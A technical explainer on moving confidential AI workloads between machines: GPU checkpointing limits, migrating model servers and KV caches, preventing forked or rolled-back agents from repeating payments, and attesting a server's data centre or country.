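According to an early NVIDIA description, the company's tool for version 550 of the driver handled only a single process, could not move a program to a different GPU, and did not support IPC memory, which separate processes share to exchange data between GPUs. The current driver can move a program to another GPU of the same type. But in 2025 Stoyanov and colleagues found that the tool did not work with NCCL, NVIDIA's standard library for communication between GPUs. In 2026 Liu and colleagues still listed the lack of support for IPC memory as an obstacle to multi-GPU inference.

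That last limit has since loosened slightly. NVIDIA's *Snapshotting GPU Workers*, the documentation for a checkpointing feature called Dynamo Snapshot, gives this status for three serving programs:

| Serving program | One GPU | Several GPUs in one server | Several servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | supported | highly experimental | in progress |
| SGLang | supported | in progress | in progress |
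| TensorRT-LLM | experimental | in progress | in progress |

The multi-GPU version for vLLM needs driver 590 or later, works only with an older form of IPC memory, and has had limited validation. NVIDIA labels the whole feature experimental. An operator could try it on the example's server but shouldn't yet rely on it for planned maintenance.

Dynamo Snapshot is meant for starting new copies of a server quickly, so it isn't live migration either. NVIDIA explained in its May 2026 introductory post that the tool takes the checkpoint after the model has loaded but before the server has answered any request. At that point the KV cache is empty, so the server can release the cache's memory, which shrank one checkpoint from about 190 GiB to 6 GiB. The server also hasn't opened its network connections yet. CRIU could not have saved them, and the new copy will have a different address anyway.

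The restore times suggest roughly what an operator could achieve in the example. A checkpoint of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was 129 GiB (about 139 GB). Standard CRIU took 119 seconds to restore it. NVIDIA's modified version took 15 seconds, and a prototype that loaded the weights separately from eight local drives took under 5 seconds. When NVIDIA published these results, neither improvement was in the released product.

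Kubernetes, the system that manages the containers, starts each new copy from a specification with a command line and settings. According to the documentation, the restored program ignores these and keeps the ones it had when NVIDIA's tool saved it, so the specification can list a setting that the running server doesn't have. The older checkpoint IDs could also mislead an auditor, because they look like measurements but are short hashes of labels such as the model's name and number format. Two checkpoints with different weights could therefore have the same ID. NVIDIA has deprecated this ID scheme and warns against treating identical specifications as proof that a checkpoint is safe to reuse.

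### No checkpointing in confidential mode

None of the tools above is known to work on a GPU in confidential mode, where the hospital's model would need them most. In *Inquiry on Checkpointing on Confidential Computing*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that the checkpointing functions fail in this mode with the message "operation not supported". According to the reply, NVIDIA supports neither checkpointing nor live migration in confidential mode because a malicious operator could move the customer's data to a machine the operator owns. NVIDIA was investigating the feature at the time, and the answer had not changed as of September 2026.

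A forum reply is weak evidence of a product's limits, but NVIDIA's documentation gives no reason to doubt it. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes for confidential mode on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs list dozens of functions that don't work, but don't mention checkpointing or migration (NVIDIA, 2025). *Supported Platforms*, NVIDIA's more recent list for confidential containers, includes several B200 GPUs in one confidential VM, whereas the 2025 notes allowed only one GPU per VM. It doesn't list Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, or mention moving a running workload.

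Intel and AMD faced the same danger that NVIDIA names, and dealt with it by having trusted software approve the destination. A similar design seems possible for GPUs. The driver inside a confidential VM could copy the GPU's memory into the VM's own encrypted memory, and the TDX module could then export it with the rest. Restoring it at the destination would be harder, because the VM would have to attest the new GPU and open a fresh encrypted session with it before the driver copied anything back, while the program is in the middle of a run and still set up to use the old GPU. Designers would also have to decide who may trigger a checkpoint, since the operator should not be able to do so at will.

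For now, a customer must choose between a GPU that protects the model from the operator and one whose state the operator can move.

### Draining, attesting and reloading

An operator can still move a confidential model server by starting a second one and transferring only the conversations. Strictly speaking, this isn't live migration, because the program on the source ends and a new one takes its place. If the operator does most of the work in advance, users may notice little difference:

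1. **Attest.** The operator starts a new confidential VM on the destination. The verifier appraises its CPU and GPUs, and the key service releases the keys.
2. **Load.** The destination loads the signed weights, checks them against the manifest and copies them to its GPUs. It also prepares its CUDA graphs.
3. **Drain.** The operator sends new conversations to the destination, while the source finishes the answers it has begun.
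4. **Hand over.** For each conversation that is still open, the source sends the text so far and the settings needed to continue. The destination rebuilds the KV cache from the text, or receives a copy of the cache over an encrypted connection.
5. **Retire.** The source stops answering for good. The operator shuts down its VM and resets its GPUs, which wipes them.

The first two steps may take minutes, but the source keeps serving during that time, so they don't lengthen the blackout. They require spare hardware, though. For confidential containers, NVIDIA requires the operator to put every GPU on a host into confidential mode and assign them all to one VM, so the operator needs an entire free server.

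Confidential mode also rules out a fast way to load model weights. Liu and colleagues report that recent systems load even trillion-parameter models in 1 to 2 seconds by copying the weights from another running server with RDMA, which transfers memory over the network without involving the operating system. According to NVIDIA's 2025 notes, the version of RDMA that reads and writes GPU memory directly is incompatible with confidential mode. All data must pass encrypted through a bounce buffer, a staging area between the VM and the GPU.

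Preparing the CUDA graphs can take longer than loading the weights. Liu and colleagues built Foundry to save the graphs once and reload them on each new server. For Qwen3-235B-A22B, this cut start-up time from 10 minutes to 3.9 seconds, though they did not test it in confidential mode. The saved archive for this model also contains 1.4 GB of compiled GPU code. The destination will execute that code, so the owner's manifest should list the archive as well as the weights.

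Draining takes as long as the longest answer in progress. At 50 tokens per second (a token is a word or part of one), an answer of 2,000 tokens takes 40 seconds. If the operator can't wait, the source can stop after any token and hand over an unfinished answer. It should send the exact tokens instead of plain text, because the same text can divide into tokens in more than one way. It also has to send the state of its random-number generator.

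Reloading is easier to verify than restoring any checkpoint, because the destination loads the weights from files with a known hash and starts the program from a measured image. Only the conversations come from the source's last state, so they are all the destination has to check for origin and order.

### The cost of moving the KV cache

The size of the KV cache follows from the model's design. Suppose the example's model has 80 layers, each with 8 key-value heads, and each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers for every token. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per number, one token needs

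$$80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \times 2\ \text{bytes} = 327{,}680\ \text{bytes} = 320\ \text{KiB}$$

A conversation of 32,768 tokens, which might include a long patient file, therefore needs about 10.7 GB. That is more than half of the 20 GB budgeted in the example for everything except the weights. Transferring it over the 12.5 GB per second link takes 0.86 seconds. In confidential mode, it takes at least that long, because the data also has to pass through the bounce buffer on both hosts.

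The alternative is to send the tokens and let the destination compute the cache again. At 4 bytes per token, the whole conversation is only 131 KB. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so the weights account for

$$2 \times (70 \times 10^9) \times 32{,}768 \approx 4.6 \times 10^{15}$$

operations. Comparing each token with all earlier ones adds about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ if the model has 64 query heads, a common number for this size. If eight GPUs each sustain 400 trillion operations per second, which is an assumption and not a measurement, the destination needs about 1.9 seconds.

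| Method | Data sent | Time for 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer the cache | 10.7 GB | 0.86 s |
| Recompute from the tokens | 131 KB | about 1.9 s |

Transfer is faster here, but recomputation would be faster on links slower than about 5.7 GB per second. Transfer compares better for longer conversations, because the work of comparing tokens grows with the square of the length, while the cache grows linearly.

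Neither delay has to fall within the blackout. A token's cache entries don't change once the model has computed them, so the source can send them while it continues to generate. At 50 tokens per second, the source adds about 16 MB of cache per second. It would generate 43 more tokens during the 0.86-second main transfer, and their 14 MB of cache would take about one millisecond to send. This is a form of pre-copy in which the serving program tracks what is new, which removes the need to track GPU pages. The destination can likewise recompute most of a conversation's cache in advance and process the last few tokens after the source stops.

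Recomputing the cache at the destination is easier to verify than transferring it. Nobody can check a transferred cache by reading it, and someone who altered it could influence the model's next answer without changing the visible conversation. The two VMs therefore have to authenticate each other and attach an authentication tag to every block. The tag should also cover the hash of the weights, the conversation's identity and the token positions, so that a genuine block can't be used in the wrong conversation or with the wrong model. The destination could also recompute a sample of the entries and compare them with the transferred ones, allowing for rounding differences.

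With recomputation, the destination builds the cache from weights it has already checked, so only the tokens and a few settings need protection in transit. If the hospital keeps its own record of the conversation, it can check the tokens by comparing a hash of that record with a hash reported by the destination.

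## Moving an agent or application and leaving only one copy running

An AI agent that calls a model on another server is much smaller than the model, so an operator can save the agent's state and restart it elsewhere without moving the virtual machine it runs in. The two hosts then don't need to be similar, so the agent can move from a phone to a server with a different type of processor, or switch to another model during the move.

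The operator also loses the protection that comes with moving a whole confidential VM. On Intel TDX, the start token and the commit prevent two copies from running at once. A saved agent is a set of files, and anybody who has them can start it twice. Both copies would have the same instructions and credentials, so both might pay the same bill, send the same message or delete the same records. A copy started from an older save might repeat actions the agent completed days ago.

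What a saved agent contains depends on the software that saved it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 systems for saving and restoring agents and sorted them by what they save:

| Type of checkpoint | Examples | What it saves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | LangGraph, CrewAI | conversation, task progress, pending steps | files and running processes |
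| Workspace | Hermes, Cline | project files, with some link to the conversation | process memory, running services, files elsewhere |
| Whole sandbox | E2B | file system, memory, running processes | everything outside the sandbox |

Wu and colleagues tested five systems on 347 tasks and restored a randomly chosen checkpoint from each run. In 67.2% of the 1,735 runs, some state that the checkpoint had left out did not match, after the restore, what the agent had when the checkpoint was saved. They counted any state that could change the task's outcome, so many of these mismatches would cause ordinary errors rather than security problems. E2B had no mismatches, because it saves the whole sandbox. But E2B lets a user start several sandboxes from one snapshot, and it cannot restore the state of an outside service such as a bank.

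### Forks, rollbacks and monotonic counters

In a fork, two copies of a program continue from the same state. If the program keeps account balances, somebody can spend the same money once from each copy. A rollback has the same effect with only one copy, which restarts from a state saved before the money was spent.

Alder, Kurnikov and colleagues showed in *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (2018) how a careless migration can allow both. They worked with SGX, an older Intel TEE that protects part of an application, called an enclave, instead of a whole VM. One of their examples is a system in which pairs of enclaves exchange payments.

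An enclave can use a monotonic counter, a number that the machine can raise but never lower, to detect old saves. The enclave raises the counter each time it saves its state and includes the new value in the save. When it restarts, it accepts only a save whose number matches the counter.

However, the counter belongs to one machine. Suppose the enclave makes save 1 on the source and then moves without its counter. The source's counter still reads 1, so the operator can restart the enclave there from save 1 while the other copy runs on the destination. The destination's new counter also reads 1 after the first save there. If the enclave can still decrypt its old saves, the operator can give the destination copy the source's save 1, and the copy will accept that save even if many newer ones exist.

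In Alder and colleagues' solution, the source deletes its counters and waits for confirmation of the deletion before any state leaves the machine. It then sends the counter values along with the key to the saved data. The destination creates a new counter at zero and adds the old value as an offset:

$$c_{\text{effective}} = c_{\text{offset}} + c_{\text{local}}$$

If the source's counter was at 41, the first save on the destination is numbered 42, and the enclave rejects all earlier saves. The destination could instead raise its counter 41 times, but machines limit how quickly a program can do this.

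After the deletion, the enclave can't restart on the source from its old saves. If the transfer fails, the data stays in a helper enclave on the source, and no copy runs until the operator fixes the fault or chooses another destination. Alder and colleagues accept this risk because SGX never guaranteed availability.

### TALOS and the destination's proof

Vasileaidis and colleagues use the same counter offsets in TALOS, their system for moving protected applications. TALOS pauses the application on the source during the transfer but shuts it down only after the destination has proved that it loaded the application correctly. The application has to cooperate by writing out its own live state. A move has four phases:

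1. **Enrolment.** Each host runs a Migration Service inside its TEE. A trusted party called the orchestrator checks the service's configuration and signs a certificate for its key. It also supplies a reference graph for each application, showing the system calls (requests to the operating system) that the application should make while reloading its state.
2. **Export.** The destination requests the application by its measurement and presents its certificate. The source checks the request, pauses the application and collects its live state, including memory, open files, keys and counter values. The two services derive a shared secret K. The source encrypts the state and sends it with an authentication code and a fresh nonce.
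3. **Verified import.** The destination decrypts the state and checks the authentication code. It launches the application, records its memory layout and the system calls it makes while reloading, and sends back a digest of these observations.
4. **Verification.** The source computes the digest it expects. If the two match, it terminates the original application and marks it as migrated. Otherwise it aborts the migration.

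The destination computes the digest in two steps:

$$S = H(\text{symbols} \,\|\, \text{segments} \,\|\, \text{system-call graph})$$

$$\text{proof} = \mathrm{HMAC}_K(S \,\|\, n)$$

Symbols are the names and addresses of the program's functions and variables, and segments are its regions of code and data in memory. HMAC is a keyed hash that only someone who knows K can compute. The nonce, n, prevents anyone from reusing the proof from an earlier move.

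This proof covers the program's layout and how it reloaded, but not the live state it loaded. A separate authentication code, HMAC_K(state), protects that state, so the source has to trust the destination's Migration Service to reject a state with the wrong code.

The published algorithms may also allow a rollback. They derive K from the hosts' long-term keys, so K is the same for every move between the same two hosts, and they don't include the nonce in the state's authentication code. If an implementation followed them literally, an attacker could substitute the encrypted state from an earlier move between those hosts. The old authentication code would still be valid, and the final proof would match as long as the program made the same system calls. Vasileaidis and colleagues do require session-bound credentials, and an implementation that used a new K for each move would prevent this substitution.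 Including the state's authentication code in the final proof would also let the source check which state the destination had loaded, but not whether that state was corrupt before the move.

Vasileaidis and colleagues say that the migration itself doesn't rely on a trusted third party. This is true once enrolment is over, but the orchestrator decides which hosts can take part and what counts as a correct reload. A host could also miss a security update after enrolment and still have a valid certificate, so the operator needs short certificate lifetimes or fresh attestation at each move.

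To prevent duplicates, each Migration Service keeps a registry of active applications and allows only one application with a given measurement. If two customers ran the same agent program on one host, the two instances would therefore look like clones. The registry is also local to each host. In the published algorithms, the source marks an application as migrated only after verification, and they don't prevent a second approved host from requesting the same application before then.

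Vasileaidis and colleagues tested TALOS on an SGX server, with 1,000 runs for each type of application. Their table lists 259 milliseconds for export, 462 for import and 86 for verification, about 807 in total, but the text gives about 550 milliseconds for the whole move. The table also lists one step with a mean above its maximum, so these figures are only a rough guide. Excluding network delays, TALOS took about twice as long as rsync, a common file-copying tool that performs none of these checks.

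### MVVM and portable agent workspaces

TALOS moves an application between hosts that can run the same program. MVVM, by Yang and colleagues, can also move an agent between different types of processor. They compile the agent to WebAssembly, a portable format for sandboxed programs, and their compiler adds points at which the agent can save its state in a form that doesn't depend on the processor. The saved state includes the program's memory, local variables and position in the code. A server with an Intel processor can then continue a program that started on an ARM phone.

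Before the transfer, the two hosts exchange attestation evidence inside the certificates for their encrypted connection. Each host compares the other's measurement with a list of approved values and checks that the other supports the interfaces the agent needs. For example, an agent that depends on an AI accelerator would not move to a host without one. The source host sends the encrypted state only if these checks succeed.

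Yang and colleagues timed the migration of a 4 GB agent workspace. Saving it took 2.1 seconds, sending the 900 MB compressed copy over a 1 Gbps link took 7.2 seconds, and restoring it took 1.8 seconds. If the agent is paused throughout, it is unavailable for about 11 seconds. Attestation took about 50 milliseconds, and encryption added less than 3% to execution time. Memory dumps taken during migration contained only encrypted data, and hosts running altered code failed attestation.

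Other parts of MVVM are only designs, without test results. These include renewing the evidence during a long transfer and chaining attestations when a move passes through intermediate hosts. In another, which Yang and colleagues call computation attestation, an accelerator runs test inputs with known answers and signs its outputs. The verifier accepts the outputs if they are close enough to the expected values.

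The migration procedure ends when the agent resumes on the destination and has no step for shutting down the source. MVVM also keeps several replicas of an agent so that one can take over when the network fails. In the tests, this takeover took up to 200 milliseconds. The replicas may diverge while disconnected and synchronise later. That works for drafting an article, one of Yang and colleagues' examples, because the system can merge the edits. But the system can't undo a payment that two replicas both made, so an operator who gives such an agent spending power needs an additional rule for which replica may act.

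### A protocol for persistent agents

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) proposes such a rule for agents that may outlast every model and machine they run on. It defines the lasting part of an agent as its identity, memory and body (its code, prompts, tools and policies). The model, host, chat accounts and harness (the program that connects the model to its tools) are all replaceable.

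If somebody copies an agent's files to two servers, both copies contain the same identity, so a name or ID can't show which copy may act. Zhao and Zhao therefore add a fencing epoch, a number that rises whenever authority passes to a new execution of the agent. Software that checks the epoch refuses work from an execution with an older number. A move has six phases:

1. **Quiesce and fence.** The source stops accepting work, finishes or cancels what it has started, and raises the epoch.
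2. **Checkpoint.** It records the versions of the agent's identity, body and memory, along with its pending work and its position in each message stream.
3. **Validate.** The software checks the hashes, formats and history of the saved state, and whether the destination has the capabilities that the agent needs.
4. **Bind.** The destination connects the agent to its own services and credentials.
5. **Rehydrate.** It loads the saved state but doesn't accept work yet.
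6. **Verify and resume.** It runs its checks, takes a new epoch, resolves any actions whose outcome is uncertain, and continues the same tasks.

A valid migration has to satisfy six invariants, which Zhao and Zhao's evidence covers only in part:

| Invariant | Requirement | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | same identity version and traceable history | an approved change of identity, or two diverging histories |
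| Memory | memory and tasks continue from the recorded state | recovery from every crash during conversion |
| Body | same code version unless somebody approves a change | a migration combined with a code change |
| Authority | at most one cooperating execution may act for the agent | a detached copy, or a crash during an outside action |
| Capability | any lost or gained capability is visible | a live move to a less capable host |
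| Self-description | the names of the new model or host don't replace the agent's identity | a host whose labels conflict with that identity |

The study used Enoch, the team's open-source implementation. In each of five round trips, an agent running on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, added up three ledger entries and paused. The team moved it to a deployment that used the assistant Muse, where it multiplied the subtotal and finished the task. The agent then returned to Codex and had to recall the result and two markers from its memory. After a separate qualification run, all five trips succeeded on the first attempt. Five control runs did the same calculations on Codex without leaving the host and also succeeded.

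The team deliberately killed the worker process that passes the agent's requests to Muse while it was waiting for a reply. The software paused the task with its checkpoint intact, and a second worker completed the task. When the team submitted a reply under the first worker's nonce, the software rejected it, and the record contains only one completion. After every export in the study, the old copy would not run.

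These tests used very simple tasks under supervision. An operator passed the requests to Muse through a chat that the trips shared, so correct recall is weak evidence that the agent's memory had moved. The worker also died while the agent was waiting for an answer, not while it was changing anything outside. Zhao and Zhao state that their results do not establish that the agent behaves the same before and after a move (behavioural equivalence). That would require separate tests of its outputs. They also do not claim that every outside action happens exactly once, or that the system would be reliable without supervision.

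### A payment interrupted by a move

Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent has to pay an invoice of €12,000. The agent runs on host A in epoch 7, and its latest save lists the payment as pending. It sends the payment order to the bank, but the connection breaks before the reply arrives. Host A needs urgent repair, so the operator moves the agent to host B in epoch 8.

The agent on host B finds a pending payment order with no reply from the bank. The bank may have paid, or it may never have received the order, and the saved state is the same either way. If the agent sends the order again, the hospital may pay twice, but if it waits for confirmation, the supplier may never get the money. Having each side acknowledge the other's messages wouldn't help, because the last acknowledgement can also get lost.

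Changing when the agent records the payment doesn't solve the problem. Wu and colleagues tested 96 workflows involving payments, messages and changes to resources. They caused a failure between the action and the save that recorded it, then resumed from the latest checkpoint. When the agent acted before recording, recovery went wrong in 90 workflows, typically because the agent repeated the action. When it recorded first, recovery went wrong in 93, because the agent treated an action it had never taken as complete.

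Each of the available mechanisms covers a different part of the problem:

| Mechanism | Who enforces it | What it prevents | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic counter | the protected program and its host | a restart from an older save | repeating an action taken since the latest save |
| Fencing epoch | the agent's software | late work from host A | actions by a copy that ignores the epoch |
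| Idempotency key | the bank | a second payment with the same key | a second payment with a new key |
| Credential revocation | the bank | new orders with the old credential | orders the bank has already carried out |

The monotonic counter prevents the operator from starting the agent on host B with last week's save, which might list dozens of paid invoices as pending. It doesn't help with the current invoice, because even the latest save is older than the payment order. If a delayed process on host A resumes and tries to send the order again, the fencing epoch prevents it, because the agent's software reads epoch 7 and blocks the order.

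An idempotency key lets the agent resend an order after a lost reply without paying the supplier twice. The key is a unique reference that the agent saves before sending the order and includes with it. The agent on host B sends the order again with the same key. If the bank has already paid, it recognises the key and doesn't pay again. If the first order never arrived, the bank pays now.

This works only if the agent reuses the key, and a language model may write a new one. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, tested this with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the Qwen3-32B model and connected to a simulated bank that detected duplicate references. After the agent made a payment, they restored it to a checkpoint taken before the payment. In all 10 trials, the agent paid again with a new re, and the bank accepted the second payment. In 10 trials without a restore,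 the agent made no duplicate payments. Ordinary software should therefore create the key and store it with the task, instead of leaving it to the model.

Zheng and colleagues propose recording every irreversible action outside the agent. When a restored agent calls a tool, a second language model would compare the call with the record. If the two mean the same thing, the system would return the earlier response without acting again. If they differ, it would block the call until somebody explicitly started a new branch of work. Zheng and colleagues have not implemented this system, and note that the second model could compare a call incorrectly or be manipulated by an attack.

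A restore can also bring back approvals that the agent has already used. For example, if a manager gives the agent a single-use token for a payment and the agent uses it, a restore can return the token and erase the agent's memory of using it. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a server that checked only the token's signature accepted it a second time in both attempts. A server that kept a record of used tokens rejected every reuse. That record has to be outside the agent's saved state, or the restore would erase it too.

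### When to abort or resume

Not every service accepts idempotency keys. Under Zhao and Zhao's rules, the agent should check with the service whether the action took place, if the service can report this reliably. Otherwise, the agent may repeat the action with the same key if the service recognises duplicates. If the service can do neither, the agent must stop instead of risking a duplicate, and a hospital employee has to call the bank.

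A lost confirmation causes the same difficulty for the move itself. Suppose host A has exported the agent but receives no reply from host B. Host B may have failed before starting the agent, or the agent may be running there while the network between the hosts is down. Two agents may be active if host A resumes its copy after a time limit, and there may be none if it keeps waiting. TALOS has this problem too, because the destination launches the application before sending its proof. If that proof is lost, the source can't tell whether another copy is running, and the published algorithms include no message to stop the destination's copy.

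Zhao and Zhao's recovery rules depend on whether the destination has become active:

- If the import fails before activation, the destination must restore any files it changed or stay inactive until somebody repairs it.
- The source may resume only after an operator has established that no destination is active.
- Once the destination is active, the source stays fenced, even if it later reconnects.

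Enoch enforces part of this automatically. It won't activate an incomplete import through its normal interface, and an exported source won't start. But when an operator cancels an export, Enoch relies on the operator to confirm that the destination is inactive and doesn't check this itself. An operator who can't reach host B could revoke its bank credential before resuming host A. A copy on host B might still run, but it couldn't send new payment orders with that credential. The operator would still need to check any orders it had already sent.

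### Copies with working credentials

Fencing works only if the software that carries out an action checks the epoch. Enoch checks it inside its own installation, but Zhao and Zhao point out that services such as Slack and Telegram don't check its epochs. The hospital's bank wouldn't either, because it checks only whether an order comes with a valid credential.

Someone who copied the agent's files and bank token from host A before the move could start the agent on a third host with the epoch check removed, or use the token without the agent. The bank would accept the thief's order even though host A was correctly fenced and host B was running in epoch 8. The idempotency key wouldn't help, because the thief could choose a new one. Zhao and Zhao explicitly exclude such copies from their guarantee. Stopping them requires the bank to check the epoch, the operator to revoke the token, or an outside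 authority to control who may act.

Revocation has to reach the bank before the stolen copy of the agent does, which is another reason to replace credentials at every move without waiting for signs of theft. Keeping the bank token out of the agent is safer. A separate gateway could hold the token, check that each order comes from the attested host in the current epoch, and forward only the orders that pass. Someone who copied the agent's files would then have no bank credential.

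## Confirming where the workload is running

The hospital's auditor approved one country, and none of the checks described so far establishes which country the server is in. A processor's attestation report identifies the chip, its firmware and the software that the VM started with. It doesn't include a location, because a processor cannot detect its own location. If someone moves a server from Frankfurt to Dublin, its reports will look the same.

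*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) describes this as evidence of what code is running without evidence of where. Customers usually rely on the region name the cloud provider displays, or look up the server's network address in a database. *Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile* (Krishnan, Smith et al., 2026), a draft for an internet standard, calls the region name an administrative label and notes that a VPN or proxy can easily fake an address. Live migration makes the address even less useful, because the workload keeps the same address when it moves.

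A claim about where a workload runs can mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Typical evidence | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The workload is on this physical machine | a chip ID in the processor's evidence that matches the operator's inventory | somebody may have moved the machine to another building |
| The machine is in this data centre | a certificate from the data centre's owner for the machine's TPM or processor | the owner may be dishonest, or may not have revoked the certificate of a machine it sold |
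| The machine is in this territory | satellite or mobile-network coordinates, or a limit derived from network delay | the signals may be false, and somebody has to decide which country the coordinates fall in |

Which claim matters depends on why the customer is asking. Krishnan and colleagues cite a rule from India's central bank that has required payment companies since 2018 to store their data only in India. For that rule, the country is what matters. A customer who fears physical attacks on the processor cares more about the building and who guards it, because a server in a stranger's garage could be in the right country and still be easy to attack.

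### Tying the VM to a data centre

Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), designed by Rezabek and colleagues, addresses the claim about which data centre the workload is running in. It combines the processor maker's evidence for the confidential VM with the cloud provider's evidence for the server's TPM. The certificate that the provider issues for the TPM's endorsement key connects the evidence to a data centre. The verifier then has to establish that the VM and the TPM are in the same chassis.

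Unless the processor's report and the TPM's evidence are tied to the same machine, an attacker could run the VM on a server at home, where the processor signs a genuine report, and forward every TPM request to a server in a reputable cloud. Both halves of the evidence would be valid, but they would come from different machines. Rezabek and colleagues call this a mix-and-match attack. It resembles relaying a whole attestation report to a key service, except that the attacker relays only the TPM's half of the evidence.

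DCEA has a version for ordinary cloud VMs and a stricter one for bare-metal servers, where the customer rents the whole machine and somebody other than the provider may run the hypervisor. On Intel hardware, the stricter version works like this:

1. **Measure the host.** When the server starts, Intel's Trusted Execution Technology measures the hypervisor, the vTPM program and a small attestation agent, and extends two registers of the physical TPM with the results.
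2. **Restrict the vTPM's key.** The vTPM creates an attestation key that works only while those two registers hold the approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the key's public half.
3. **Name the key in the VM's report.** The VM obtains a quote, a signed copy of the vTPM's registers, that includes the verifier's nonce n. It then requests a processor report containing

$$B = H(AK_{\text{pub}} \,\|\, n)$$

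4. **Compare.** The verifier checks both signatures and their certificates and recomputes B. It also compares the vTPM's registers with the VM's measurements in the processor's report. Both record the same boot, so they should agree.

AK_pub is the public half of the vTPM's attestation key. For an ordinary cloud VM, the provider runs the vTPM and certifies its key, so the connection depends on the provider's integrity rather than on hardware. Rezabek and colleagues accept this weaker guarantee because a provider that attacked its own machines would lose more in reputation than it could gain.

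The TPM's certificate and a unique hardware ID in the processor's evidence identify the machine. Agreement between the two sets of measurements doesn't identify it, because two servers with the same software produce the same values.

Rezabek and colleagues argue that mix-and-match attacks fail because the vTPM's key won't work on another machine. This rules out copying the key, but not a live relay, which leaves the key where it is. An attacker could rent an approved server, leave its software unaltered so that the key keeps working, and try to pass it questions from the VM at home. The approved software would have to reject requests from a VM on another machine, and customers should ask how it would detect them. A provider could remove the doubt by certifying which processor and TPM are in the same server, so that the verifier could check the pair.

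Rezabek and colleagues also give a formal proof, in a framework where a protocol is secure if no observer can distinguish it from an ideal version. The ideal version here is a TEE that can truthfully attest that it runs in the cloud. The attacker controls the host's software and the network. The proof assumes that:

- the provider guards its servers and certifies only its own TPMs;
- the makers of the processor and TPM issue genuine keys, and nobody can forge a signature made with them;
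- nobody tampers with the hardware or exploits an unknown flaw in it;
- a server that leaves the building takes no usable keys with it.

One step of the proof also relies on a signature transformation that the underlying framework defines in a conjecture. The proof treats relays as the informal argument does, so the doubt about a live relay remains. It also can't protect the hospital from a provider that lies about its own buildings.

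The certificates for a cloud vTPM often include the region and availability zone. A verifier can use them to identify the workload's territory, but must trust the provider to report it accurately. Customers who don't want to publish these details can have the VM check its location against the permitted territory and release only the result.

The check takes little time. Averaged over 500 runs, a vTPM quote took about 0.3 seconds, a processor report on Google Cloud 0.05 seconds, and the comparison 0.2 seconds. Rezabek and colleagues put the total at roughly 0.6 seconds. A hardware TPM took about 0.55 seconds, and the processor report took 1.1 seconds on a local bare-metal server, so the stricter version could take nearly 2 seconds if the steps run one after another. The workload can keep running during the check.

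Few customers can use DCEA yet. Of the five cloud providers that Rezabek and colleagues compared, only Google Cloud offered what both versions need. The design doesn't work with AMD's SEV-SNP, whose reports include the VM's launch measurement but no registers for measuring software that loads later.

### The draft standard for geofencing

A draft by Krishnan and colleagues addresses the claim about territory by defining a bundle of evidence that a host sends to a verifier. The verifier checks the host's integrity and location together.

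For integrity, the bundle shows that the TPM comes from an accepted manufacturer, that the firmware and operating system match approved values, and that a program called the workload identity agent is unaltered. This agent gives workloads on the host their credentials. For location, the host has a satellite receiver, a mobile modem or both. The TPM signs its registers together with the value

$$q = H(K, s, \ell, p, n, t, a)$$

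where K is the TPM's public attestation key, s a hash that ties the sensor to the TPM, ℓ a hash of the location data, p the privacy setting, n the nonce, t the time and a the hash of the agent. If somebody substitutes location data from another host, the verifier computes a different q and rejects the bundle.

A valid signature doesn't make the coordinates true, since the TPM signs whatever the sensor delivers. Ordinary satellite signals carry no proof of origin, and an attacker can imitate them with a radio transmitter. Europe's Galileo system offers authenticated navigation messages, which make this much harder. A false base station can mislead a modem that reports which cell it is using, so the draft prefers locations that the network operator determines from its own equipment. Even then, a compromised or coerced operator could sign a false location. The draft suggests four levels of trust:

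| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Low | one unauthenticated satellite fix |
| Medium | several satellite systems with checks for sudden jumps and other anomalies, or the mobile operator's statement alone |
| High | authenticated satellite signals, or medium-level satellite evidence plus the mobile operator's statement |
| Highest | authenticated satellite signals, the mobile operator's statement and anomaly checks |

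The combinations are stronger because an attacker has to defeat two unrelated systems at once. However, the mobile operator signs only the location data, without the nonce, the time or the host's key. A statement signed in Frankfurt last month would still have a valid signature today, so the verifier has to trust the measured agent to fetch a new one. The public reference implementation can also fall back to reading the location from a configuration file. Anyone who can edit that file can set the location, so a customer's policy should reject evidence that relies on it.

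Most servers have neither a satellite receiver nor a modem. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that a few equipped hosts could serve as anchors for a cluster, perhaps using precise timing to show that the other servers are nearby, but they leave the method to later documents. For cloud hosts, they expect the provider to state the zone or region. The hospital would then be trusting the provider again, although the statement would come with evidence about the host.

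The draft also lets a host prove that it is inside an approved zone without revealing its coordinates. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that the hidden coordinates lie within a published boundary and reveals nothing else. However, false coordinates inside the boundary also produce a valid proof. A programming error, such as careless rounding at the edge of the zone, can also make a false claim pass, so the draft requires an independent audit of the calculation. Krishnan and colleagues consider this method unnecessary for servers in known data centres, whose addresses are rarely secret. It is more useful for phones and equipment on a customer's premises.

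Even accurate coordinates don't establish which country a workload is in without a map from coordinates to legal jurisdictions. Someone with the authority to do so has to keep that map current. The draft also leaves this to future work.

The document is far from being a standard. In slides for a meeting of the IETF, the internet's main standards body, Krishnan and colleagues asked the attestation working group to adopt an earlier version. In August 2026, the June version was still an individual draft, with no place in the process that leads to a published standard. It expires on 15 December 2026 unless they renew or replace it. An auditor can already use it as a list of questions to ask an operator.

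### Distance from network delay

No message travels faster than light, so the time a machine takes to answer limits how far away it can be. If a verifier sends a challenge and receives the answer after a round trip of T seconds, the distance d satisfies

$$d \le \frac{vT}{2}$$

where v is the speed of the signal, about 300,000 km per second for light in a vacuum and about 200,000 km per second in ordinary optical fibre.

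| Round trip | Limit at the speed of light | Limit through fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km |
| 2 ms | 300 km | 200 km |
| 5 ms | 750 km | 500 km |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |

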